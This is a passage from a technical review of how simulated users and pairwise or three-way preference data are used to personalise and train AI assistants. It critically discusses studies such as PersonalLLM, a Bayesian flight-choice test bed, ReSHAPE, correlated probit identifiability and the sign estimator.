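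The score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers. This distance measures how many answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, and how far they would have to move along the answer scale. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.84 means the simulated shares are off by 16 percentage points, for example 66 to 34 where the public is split evenly. A population that answered at random would also score 0.84 on any question where the public splits 66 to 34. A score of 0.84 is therefore hard to judge without knowing what random answers would score on the whole collection.

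Zollo and colleagues point out that 0.839 is higher than any language model scored in the original OpinionQA study. The models in their comparison are two from AI21 Labs and OpenAI's ada and text-davinci-003, all from 2022 or earlier. The small, primitive ada scored about 0.82 for most groups of Americans, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70. The measure evidently gives higher scores for a spread of answers like the public's, so a model tuned to give one confident answer does badly. Beating these models is little evidence of how PersonalLLM compares with a current model playing a thousand different people.

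The simulated users also represented 59 of 60 demographic groups better than the four language models did. Each group's score compares the whole simulated population's answers with that group's, so the scores of 0.817 for conservatives and 0.833 for liberals don't show that the population contains convincing members of both groups.

The simulated users could match the polls perfectly, and their tastes in answers could still be wrong. One poll question measures how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions, but the replies don't show whether the same people like short answers or bullet points. To calibrate the weights, a developer would need records of people choosing among several answers to the same prompt, preferably with many choices by each person.

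The researchers do not claim that their simulated users are "a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior", and they note that nobody has tested whether the users match any particular group of people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test image-recognition programs, which had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog.
Sorting dogs by breed was not a realistic task either, but progress on it carried over to useful applications. The analogy is imperfect because the photographs showed real dogs, but nobody knows whether any real person has the tastes in PersonalLLM.

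### What the test bed can show

An assistant has little information about a new user's tastes, so it may help to use data from earlier users with similar tastes. Zollo and colleagues tested this with a database of 10,000 simulated users. For each new user, they found the 20 most similar earlier users and showed the assistant some answers that those users had liked. With the best similarity measure, this worked slightly better than showing it the new user's own favourite answers to unrelated prompts.

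The experiment probably favours borrowing. Its users cluster around ten reward models, so a new user has roughly a thousand near-copies in the database. Real people may not cluster so tightly, and their nearest neighbours would then be less helpful.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used PersonalLLM to study personalised reward models, which predict which of two answers a particular user will prefer. These models were much less accurate for users with rare tastes. One method was right 89 per cent of the time for the majority of users and 70 per cent for the minority. Another was right 89 per cent of the time for the majority but only 34 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. An ordinary reward model, which ignored who the user was, scored 88 and 57 per cent.

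This is a good use for simulated users, because the researchers know each one's true preferences and can see which users a method works poorly for. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model that raised the two figures to 91 and 75. The size of the gap depends on how many users have rare tastes and how unusual those tastes are, and in PersonalLLM the choice of reward models and α determines both. The result is a reason to look for the same problem among real users, but it doesn't show how large the problem would be.

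### Inferring a traveller's tastes from flight choices

PersonalLLM's users have tastes that are hard to describe in words. The second test bed uses tastes so simple that a program can compute exactly what an assistant should conclude from each choice. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated travellers who choose flights by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A flight's utility is

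V = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

where each x is one of these features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each θ is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A traveller with −1 on price strongly prefers cheap flights, and one with 0.5 mildly prefers expensive ones. Leaving out the traveller who is indifferent to everything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers. Each always picks the flight with the highest utility.

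The assistant has five rounds to learn a traveller's tastes. In each round it sees three flights, recommends one, then finds out which one the traveller chose. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights.

A program called the Bayesian Assistant serves as a benchmark. It starts by giving each of the 624 travellers the same probability. After each choice, it sets the probability of every traveller who would have chosen differently to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then averages the weights of the remaining travellers and recommends the flight that is best under those averages.

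For example, suppose three flights differ only in price and duration:

| Flight | Price | Duration | Utility for Ann (price −1, duration −0.5) | Utility for Ben (price −1, duration −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

Ann chooses A and Ben chooses B. If the assistant sees its traveller choose A, it knows for certain that this is not Ben.

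The next table shows how often various assistants recommended the right flight, in per cent. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| People acting as the assistant | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
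| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations | 57 | 76 |

Most of the untrained language models learned little after the first round, and people weren't very good at the task either. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Training helped a great deal, and Gemma learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the correct answers, although many of the guesses were wrong. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the guesses being reasonable conclusions from the evidence so far, while the correct answer often cannot be inferred after one round. Random mistakes did not have the same effect. Gemma reached only 45 per cent when the researchers trained it on correct answers with 40 per cent replaced by random wrong ones.

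### People in place of the simulated travellers

Qiu and colleagues then recruited 500 people to play the traveller. Each person first rated how much they cared about the four features and then chose among three flights five times. The researchers had asked them to choose in line with their ratings, but only 60 per cent of the choices matched what the ratings implied. Random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time.

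All the assistants were much less accurate with people than the best ones had been with simulated travellers, and their ranking changed. The untrained language models, which had been close to guessing in the simulation, did well with people from the start but still did not improve over the rounds. The trained models did improve and overtook the Bayesian Assistant. In some model families, the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses also beat the untrained version, but its large lead from the simulation had shrunk.

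One reason is that people's tastes are predictable. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) mention that language models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption works poorly with the simulated travellers, because 40 per cent of them prefer to pay more, but well with people, because most said they preferred cheaper flights. When Qiu and colleagues tested untrained Gemma on only those simulated travellers whose tastes matched some participant's ratings, its accuracy rose from 37 to around 60 per cent.

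The uniform mix of travellers therefore made the untrained models look worse than they would be in practice. An assistant that assumes everyone is typical will fail people with unusual tastes, and the uniform mix is still useful for detecting this because a realistic population would contain few such people. A developer could report results for both mixes.

The other reason is noise, and it affects the Bayesian Assistant most. The program permanently rules out a traveller's weights after a single choice that doesn't fit them. If each choice had an independent 60 per cent chance of matching a person's ratings, the first four choices would all match for only 13 per cent of people. For everyone else, the program would have discarded the stated weights before the last round. A few inconsistent choices can rule out all 624 travellers, and Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero.

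Some of the mismatch comes from preferences the model cannot represent rather than from noise in people's choices. Someone might care about stops 0.7 times as much as about price, which the five possible weights cannot express, or refuse to leave before eight in the morning but have no preference among later times. Such a person could choose consistently and still seem to contradict their ratings.

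People also seem to differ in how consistent they are. If every choice had an independent 60 per cent chance of matching the participant's ratings, 34 per cent of participants would have matched theirs in at least four of the five rounds, but 40 per cent did. A simulation would reproduce this better if both the scale and the tastes varied from person to person.

### Why a traveller without noise is too easy to read

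A simulated traveller who always picks the flight with the highest utility reveals far more with each choice than a person does. Ann's utility for flight A is only 0.05 higher than for flight B, yet an assistant that sees her choose A once can rule out that she is Ben.

Now suppose both choose by logit with a scale of 1. Ann then picks A 36 per cent of the time and Ben 30 per cent. If the traveller chooses A, the odds that it is Ann rather than Ben rise by a factor of only 1.2. At a scale of 10, where choices are quite consistent, they rise by a factor of 12. So an assistant that needs five rounds to learn a simulated traveller's tastes might need many more to learn a person's.

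Without noise, an assistant also can't fully tell from a traveller's choices how strong their preferences are. Qiu and colleagues point out that a traveller with a weight of −0.5 on every feature makes the same choices as one with −1 on every feature. The 624 travellers therefore include 80 pairs who always choose alike, leaving 544 distinct patterns of choice. Under logit, the traveller with the weaker preferences would choose less consistently, so an assistant could learn that this traveller doesn't care much.

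Qiu and colleagues also tested a noisy traveller, who picks one of the worse flights with a fixed probability. When this probability was between 10 and 60 per cent, the trained Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant. They conclude that language models are more robust to noise than explicit programs. A fairer test would have used a Bayesian program that allows for noise, with logit probabilities in place of ones and zeros, so that an odd choice made a possible traveller less likely without ruling them out. The program could also have started from the tastes common among real people. Such a program might well have outperformed Gemma despite the noise. The test also used constant noise, as AlpacaFarm does, rather than logit noise.

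Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, reused the same task but replaced some of the traveller's five choices with random ones. Without random choices, the trained Gemma recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84 per cent of the time. One random choice did not significantly change this figure, but three lowered it. The Bayesian Assistant treats every choice as evidence of the traveller's preferences, even a random one, so high agreement after a random choice could mean that both inferred the same wrong preferences.

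### People judging personalised answers

In both test beds, the assistant receives clean records of which options a user liked. In practice, it often has to work out a user's tastes from past conversations about other things. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took 550 real chatbot conversations from 50 users and had people check three steps: noting facts about the user, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing a personalised answer.

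The first step was harder with real conversations than with the synthetic ones researchers commonly use for such tests. People rejected or doubted an additional 22 per cent of the facts a language model had extracted. More than half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralisations, such as noting that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In another case, the model credited the user with five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

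In the second step, people judged about 20 per cent of the facts to be relevant to a given prompt, while five language models judged 40 to 60 per cent to be relevant. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.60 between language models, 0.43 between people, and 0.30 between a language model and a person. Agreement among several language models used as simulated users would therefore be poor evidence that they judge as people do, since the models share a tendency to consider more facts relevant.

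The third step compared each personalised answer with a generic one. People judged 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers to be equal to or worse than the generic ones. Language models acting as judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did. Several of these models rated answers higher when they mentioned the user's interests outright ("Given your interest in machine learning…"), but such mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings.

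The best of these judges had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings, and reward models trained on those ratings reached about 0.3. This is a reason for caution about PersonalLLM, which uses reward models to decide whether a personalised answer has pleased the user. But some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people. The correlation between one annotator's ratings and another's was only 0.33.

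The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, so they could tell whether an answer used a fact about the user sensibly, but not whether that user would have liked it. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that language models are poor substitutes for human judges than to the claim that personalisation fails users.

### Would people accept the same trade-offs?

PersonalLLM and the flight test both assume that utility is additive, so enough of one good thing can make up for too little of another. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption with people on a small scale.

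In the ReSHAPE test bed, a trip planner has to discover what a traveller would accept. Someone might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily take one rated 3.3 if the meals cost less than $30. Each simulated traveller has six hidden preferences of low, medium or high importance. The program calculates a plan's utility by adding up how far it exceeds or falls short of expectations on each preference, then subtracting a penalty for overspending. The traveller accepts any plan whose utility is at most 0.05 below that of the best plan meeting the original request, unless it violates the traveller's one deal-breaker.

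In the user study, 20 students each judged six trips. They read a description of a traveller and chose between a plan that met the traveller's request and one that did not. In half of the cases, the second plan compensated with something the traveller valued. In the other half, it offered something the traveller did not care about. The simulated traveller prefers the second plan when it offers something they value and the first plan when it does not.

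The students agreed with the simulated traveller in 70 per cent of the cases with a worthwhile trade-off and in 82 per cent of the others, or 76 per cent overall (95 per cent confidence interval 66 to 85). Most students sided with the simulated traveller in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Because the students disagreed with one another, no simulated traveller that always gives the same answer to the same scenario could have agreed with them in more than 76 per cent of cases.

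The additive rule therefore predicted the majority's choice about as well as possible. But simulated users without noise get higher agreement rates. A simulated traveller who chose at random in the same proportions as the students would agree with them only 67.5 per cent of the time, although it would reproduce their behaviour much better than one without noise. A developer who picked the simulator with the highest agreement rate would get users who are too consistent. Comparing the simulated and real shares for each option in each scenario would avoid this.

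The study also provides little evidence about people's own tastes. The students chose for a traveller whose description identified the features that mattered and listed the decoy's advantage as unimportant. They showed that they could apply someone else's priorities roughly as the formula does. The researchers had also picked scenarios whose trade-offs were easy to understand from a short profile.

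It also did not test the rules of conversation, which affect ReSHAPE's main result. With the same language model and feedback limit, an agent that showed the traveller plans outside the request led to an acceptable trip 35 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for an agent that only asked questions. However, each question could concern only one feature, such as whether the traveller prefers cheaper meals. The agent was not allowed to ask whether the traveller would accept a lower-rated restaurant for half the price, which a person could easily answer.

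Showing plans could also help more with people than in the simulation. The simulated traveller's preferences are fixed from the start, but the researchers note that real users may form or change theirs as they see the options. Someone who has never thought about restaurant ratings may not know how to answer a question about them until they have two options to compare.

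## Pairwise votes on AI responses and what they reveal about a population

Most human data on AI assistants are votes between two responses. Developers buy them from annotators to train reward models, and websites such as LM Arena collect them from visitors to rank language models. Because these votes are plentiful, they are the obvious data for calibrating a synthetic population. But even an unlimited number of them does not always determine how people would choose among three responses.

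Suppose an assistant can answer in three styles, A, B and C. In the first population, all six rankings of the styles are equally common. In the second, half the people rank A over B over C, and the other half rank C over B over A. Everyone votes according to their own ranking. The table gives percentages.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on any pair | 50/50 | 50/50 |
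| Favourite is A, B or C | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 0, 50 |
| Of those who prefer A to B, share who prefer B to C | 33 | 100 |

A logit fitted to either population's votes gives the three styles equal utility and predicts that a third of people will choose each when offered all three. This is right for the first population, but in the second nobody chooses B. A developer who can offer only two styles should offer the second population A and C, which gives everyone their favourite, whereas A and B would do so for only half. In the first population, any two styles include the favourite of two thirds of people.

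The last row shows that the missing information is available if the developer knows which votes came from the same person. Two votes per person, on different pairs, would distinguish these populations. But training pipelines usually pool the votes, and many people cast very few. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) points out that in LM Arena's data from January 2024, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, or fewer than three per user on average.

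### What a third option adds

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (*Learning Correlated Reward Models*, 2026) prove that the problem is general. They study the correlated probit model, in which the utilities of n responses follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariances describe, for instance, whether people who like one detailed answer also tend to like another. As with logit, choices don't reveal the level or scale of the utilities, so they fix the average utility at zero and the sum of the variances at n.

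With three or more responses, they show, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ produce exactly the same pairwise votes. The probability that response i beats response j is

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢᵢ + σⱼⱼ − 2σᵢⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the σ's are entries of Σ. If all the means are equal, every probability is one half, whatever the correlations. Counting the unknowns shows why unequal means don't solve the problem. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and μ and Σ together have n − 2 more free parameters than that. For three responses, that makes three vote shares and four unknowns.

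Their second theorem states that the unknowns become identifiable once people also choose the best of three. The key step is a subtraction:

P(i over j over k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of the three)

People who prefer j to k either rank j first or rank it between i and k, so subtracting the share who rank j first leaves the share who rank it between i and k. In the example, the share who rank A over B over C is 50 − 33 = 17 per cent in the first population and 50 − 0 = 50 per cent in the second. The pairwise votes are still necessary because the three shares in a best-of-three choice add up to 100 per cent, so they supply only two independent numbers for the four unknowns.

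The rest of the proof is geometric. Subtracting the average from a person's three utilities gives a point on a plane. Three lines through the origin, each where two of the utilities are equal, cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ordering. The population forms an elliptical cloud of points on this plane, and the share of people with each ordering is the fraction of points in that wedge.

1. The vote on a pair shows how far the centre of the cloud lies from one of the lines, measured in standard deviations.
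2. If the plane is stretched so that the cloud becomes circular, the lines tilt. The share of people in a wedge then depends on the angle between its two lines, so the shares reveal the angles.
3. The original angles are known, so the new ones show how much stretching it took, and hence the original shape of the cloud.
4. With more than three responses, the same pair occurs in many triples. The variance of the difference between i and j must be the same in all of them, which puts the triples on a common scale.

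To turn this into an estimator, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fit individual triples and combine the results. The number of triples they need grows roughly with n² rather than n³. The guarantee requires each ordering of any three responses to have at least some probability γ, which would exclude the second population in the example. The required sample size also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, which is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸ because γ can be at most one sixth. The theorem therefore shows how the need for data grows with the number of responses, but not how much data a developer would have to collect. In their experiments, they used ordinary maximum likelihood instead.

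These experiments tested whether a model, given someone's ranking of four items, can predict which of two others they prefer. On artificial data with equal means and strong correlations, a probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time. Logit and a probit trained on pairs were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

The results on real data, which were rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films, were much less striking. When every person had ranked every sushi in the set, the best-of-three probit was right 68 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for logit and 65 per cent for the pairwise probit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the overall improvement over logit modest, but even that overstates it. In 16 comparisons, rounded to whole percentages, the best-of-three probit was ahead of logit once, behind once and level 14 times.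 They explain that some items in these datasets are simply more popular than others, which logit captures well. The best-of-three probit did beat the pairwise probit in nearly all the comparisons, but this mainly shows that fitting correlations does harm when the data cannot identify them.

Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The logit model's best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular but appeal to the same people. The best-of-three probit's menu had sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Sea urchin is divisive, but people who dislike tuna tend to enjoy it, so more people found their favourite on the menu. A developer choosing which two answer styles to offer has the same problem, because the two most popular styles may appeal to the same users.

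In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue that three-way preferences are necessary when developers cannot observe how annotators differ. However, three long answers take more effort to compare than two. Daskalakis told MIT News, in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, that pairwise comparison is so common partly because it is much easier than giving an item a precise score. The researchers derived the three-way choices in the sushi, joke and film experiments from rankings and ratings, so the experiments don't show how well people choose among three options.

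### Near-copies in preference training

Collecting larger choice sets can make matters worse if the developer keeps using logit. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Logit wrongly predicts that adding "feline" will take votes from "dog" as well as from "cat", as with the two detailed answers in the first section.

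Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer cats. When people choose among all three messages, 30 per cent choose "cat", 30 per cent "feline" and 40 per cent "dog". A reward model based on logit assigns "dog" the highest utility, by ln(40/30) = 0.29, and an assistant trained to maximise the score will guess "dog". If people had voted only between "cat" and "dog", "cat" would have been ahead by ln(60/40) = 0.41.

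This error penalises an assistant for already writing what most people like. Suppose a share ζ of its answers are of the popular kind, and annotators choose the best of k answers that it has written. Xu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, training makes the assistant produce only the unpopular kind if the majority is smaller than

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

The threshold is how often people would pick the popular kind if they clicked at random on choice sets containing both kinds. In a logit model, any rate below it is a sign of low quality. If 80 per cent of answers are the popular kind, the threshold is 50 per cent for pairs, 60 per cent for three answers and 66 per cent for four, and it approaches 80 per cent for very long lists.

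The researchers also trained a reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer concise answers 30 per cent of the time and informative ones 70 per cent. When each choice set had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test cases. When each set had one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy dropped below 50 per cent. The simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70 per cent of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, giving each about 23 per cent, less than the short answer's 30. Because the experiment used simulated annotators and reported only one question, it shows how this failure can happen but not how often it does.

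Pairwise votes prevent this failure, but not every failure of the same kind. Inclusive learning trains an assistant to give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one idea, which can be phrased in 10 ways, and 40 per cent prefer another. If the second idea also has 10 phrasings, the assistant expresses the more popular idea 60 per cent of the time. If the second idea has 100 phrasings, that falls to 13 per cent, because the method gives each phrasing its own share. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which can be worded in more ways.

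Near-copies can also distort an ordinary reward model trained on pairwise comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on the finding that, if each pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the other answers in the data. That average depends on which other answers the data includes, so adding near-copies can change the ranking.

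In a hypothetical example, three descriptions of Paris emphasise romance, art and food respectively. Forty-five per cent of readers rank them romance, art, food; 25 per cent art, romance, food; 15 per cent art, food, romance; and 15 per cent food, romance, art. The table shows the win rates in per cent before and after the developer adds a near-copy of the food description.

| Description | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average before | Average after |
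|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 60 | 70 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Art | 40 | – | 85 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| Food | 30 | 15 | – | 22.5 | 31.7 |

Art overtakes romance because it is compared with food a second time. No reader has changed their mind, and romance still wins 60 per cent of its votes against art.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy then shares the original's weight instead of adding to it. Bobu and colleagues' LESS model applies a similar correction to a single choice among robot paths. In Procaccia and colleagues' case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator. Adding near-copies changed the standard model's top-scoring topic from romance to art but hardly changed the weighted model's scores. Procaccia and colleagues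 say that this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly, and calculating the weights requires a numerical measure of similarity. That assumption could fail for factual answers. Two descriptions of a medicine may differ only in one digit of the dose, but a reader who knows the right dose will value them very differently.

### Average preferences in a mixed population

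Even with no near-copies, a single Bradley–Terry model can misjudge what a population prefers on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two types of user. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer a new answer to the old one by 1 unit of utility, 30 per cent prefer the old one by M units, and everyone votes by logit with a scale of 1.

| M | True average utility of the new answer | Votes for the new answer, % | Fitted utility |
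|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6 | +0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2 | +0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2 | +0.05 |

The fitted model favours the new answer in every row, although users are worse off with it on average. The votes are nearly the same whether the minority's objection is moderate or enormous, because someone who already votes for the old answer nearly every time can hardly vote for it more often. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can correct this error from pairwise votes alone. Even with two people and unlimited votes, the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large.

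When responses differ in many attributes, the distortion affects the direction of the estimated tastes. Aouad and colleagues show that if the attribute differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the fitted coefficients are proportional to a weighted average of everyone's coefficients. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the probability that they choose the first response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair where the person is equally likely to choose either response, and about 0.01 where they choose one response 99% of the time.

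Under the paper's formula, a person's weight falls only about as fast as their coefficients grow, so the influence of a person with very strong preferences levels off instead of disappearing. A person whose utilities typically differ by 10 gets about 1.9 times the influence of a person whose utilities typically differ by 1, whereas an average of utilities would give them ten times as much. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that, in the limit, the model ignores the people who care most.

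It is also not obvious that they should get ten times as much. The calculation assumes that everyone's votes are equally noisy, so it counts consistent voting as strong preference. As with the engineers and students in the first section, the consistent voters may have read more carefully.

Extra information about the voters can help, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that training an assistant for the average across types of user requires it. One way to get it is to ask the same person to vote on the same pair again. In the example with M = 10, a person's repeated votes would agree 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if everyone had the same slight preference for the new answer.

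Aiyer and Shao calculated how many repetitions would be enough to rank language models by average utility. With the simplest method, which estimates each user's utilities and averages them, the number needed can quadruple each time the smallest gap between two models halves. Better methods add only a fixed number of repetitions each time the gap halves, and one of them uses a small constant number on average. But the proofs assume that utilities have known limits, that everyone has the same, known scale, and that a person's repeated votes are independent. Real users may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make their preferences look stronger than they are.

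Response times could provide similar information without additional questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues model a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster votes. In this model, votes and response times together identify the average preference. With long AI answers, though, a vote may be slow only because the person was reading. Developers can also let people say they are undecided. In simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026), this option considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn one person's priorities.

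### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' own solution needs no extra data, but it assumes that tastes in the population are distributed symmetrically around their average. Under this assumption, the response that wins a majority of votes also has the higher average utility. When two responses have equal average utility, each person who prefers one is balanced by someone who prefers the other equally strongly, so the vote is 50/50. Raising one response's average utility then moves the vote in its favour. A mixed logit with normally distributed tastes satisfies this assumption.

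Maximum likelihood fits the size of every majority. In a mixed population, these sizes don't follow a single logistic curve, so fitting them pulls the coefficients away from the average. The sign estimator uses only the predicted winner of each vote. It chooses the coefficients that correctly predict the most individual votes, and a near miss counts as much as a large error. Because this count changes in jumps, a smooth curve that gets steeper during training replaces it as an approximation. Developers can add the sign estimator to an existing pipeline by replacing one formula.

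When a method ignores the sizes of the majorities, the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes eight times as many votes. Standard methods need only four times as many when their model is correct.

The assumption also excludes the two-type example above, where many users have a mild preference and a few have a strong one. The new answer wins 51 to 53 per cent of the votes, so the sign estimator would favour it too. Whether the method helps therefore depends on whether strong objections are concentrated on one side, which pooled votes don't show.

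To test the method, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", personas based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. For each of 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one response to the other. The researchers fitted a separate set of coefficients to each twin, so they knew the true average, and then generated votes.

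With 200,000 votes, the angle between the estimated and true average tastes was 63° for the standard method and 41° for the sign estimator, where 90° would mean no relationship. The standard method favoured the wrong answer on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8 per cent. The angles make both methods look worse than they are, since a 63° error would produce the wrong winner for 35 per cent of pairs, not 12, if responses varied equally in every direction. The sign estimator also outperformed latent class models with two, three and five types, even though those models used information about which votes came from the same twin.

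The twins' tastes were not designed to be symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption. But a logit model generated the votes, and the twins differed little, with the probabilities of any two twins 10 percentage points apart on average. When the researchers exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. Earlier work found that such twins predicted their real counterparts' answers to other survey questions with about 88 per cent accuracy, but the researchers in this study did not check whether the twins shared those people's tastes in AI answers.

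The version of *The Sign Estimator* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 adds tests on real human feedback and reports that its method predicts more accurately than the standard one. These tests can check predicted votes but not average utility, which nobody can observe.

Even where it works, the sign estimator is of limited use for building simulated users. It recovers the direction of the average tastes but not their scale or how much people's tastes differ. In the example with styles A, B and C, all the averages are equal in both populations, so the estimator could not tell the two populations apart.

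### Decoys and other context effects

In any random utility model, including the correlated probit, adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one. People's choices sometimes break this rule when a third option is added to a pair, a problem that cannot arise with pairs alone. *Reason-Based Choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment in which 106 people chose between six dollars and an elegant Cross pen, and 36 per cent chose the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a second, less attractive pen. Only 2 per cent did, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46 per cent.

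The second pen is a decoy because it is clearly worse than the Cross pen but not clearly worse than the money. It may give people a reason to choose the better pen. Under logit, the Cross pen's share should have fallen from 36 to 35 per cent.

The experiment is weak evidence on its own, because with groups of this size the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points. The case for the effect comes from many similar experiments, beginning with Huber, Payne and Puto in 1982, but more recent attempts to reproduce it have often failed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found the effect mainly when numbers described every attribute, as with a toaster oven rated 7.2 for durability. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. In the same year, Yang and Lynn reported that only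 11 of their 91 attempts had produced a reliable effect. Huber and colleagues replied that nobody should expect the effect when people have strong preferences or don't notice that the decoy is worse.

Decoys may matter little when people vote between two answers from an assistant, because reading answers is more like tasting a drink than comparing numbers in a table. Decoys could matter more on a page that compares subscription plans by price and message limit. A developer would have to test both cases to know.

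A mixed population violates IIA even if every person in it follows logit, so researchers looking for context effects have to rule out that simpler explanation. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tried to separate context effects from differences between people. They showed people a picture of a food and asked which of three or four others was most similar to it. In one question, the options were a kiwi, a raspberry and a third food. More people chose the kiwi when the third food was a strawberry, and more chose the raspberry when it was a pear.

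Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) failed both in 19 pairs of questions designed to provoke violations and in a survey with randomly chosen foods. The violations were moderate. In a model that let each food's score vary between choice sets, scores typically shifted by 0.2 to 0.3, enough to change the odds between two foods by about a quarter to a third.

Corrêa and colleagues then tested whether the participants in the second survey were alike. They calculated how surprising each person's answers were, given everyone's answers, and compared the most and least surprising participants. The test first rejected a uniform population, but no longer did after they removed one outlier. They concluded that the violations probably came from context effects.

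That conclusion is too strong, because the test detects unusual individuals but not evenly mixed groups. The population where half rank A over B over C and half rank the reverse would pass as uniform, because everyone's answers are equally surprising. A mixed population would also produce the votes in the fruit example. If some people judge similarity by colour, a strawberry will take votes mainly from the raspberry and a pear mainly from the kiwi. Even if the study's participants did all judge similarity the same way, people probably differ more in what they like.

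Showing the same people both versions of a choice set would be more informative. Another test is to look for an existing option whose share rises when a new one is added, since no mixture of tastes can produce that. A developer who has both pairwise votes and best-of-three choices can check for such a rise with the subtraction used by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. In the pen experiment, the share of people who rank the second pen over the Cross pen over the money would be 36 − 46 = −10 per cent. A share can't be negative, so if a larger sample confirmed that figure, no random utility model could fit both sets of choices.

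## Conjoint surveys and click tests answered by language models

Votes on whole responses show which response people prefer, but not which of its features they like. To measure preferences for individual features, market researchers and political scientists use conjoint experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes the researcher varies at random. A developer might ask users to choose between subscriptions that differ in price, speed and message limit. Because the attributes vary independently, a logit fitted to the choices can estimate the weight of each.

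A language model can answer the same questions for much less money. Researchers can then fit the same logit to both sets of answers and compare the coefficients.

### Willingness to pay and scale

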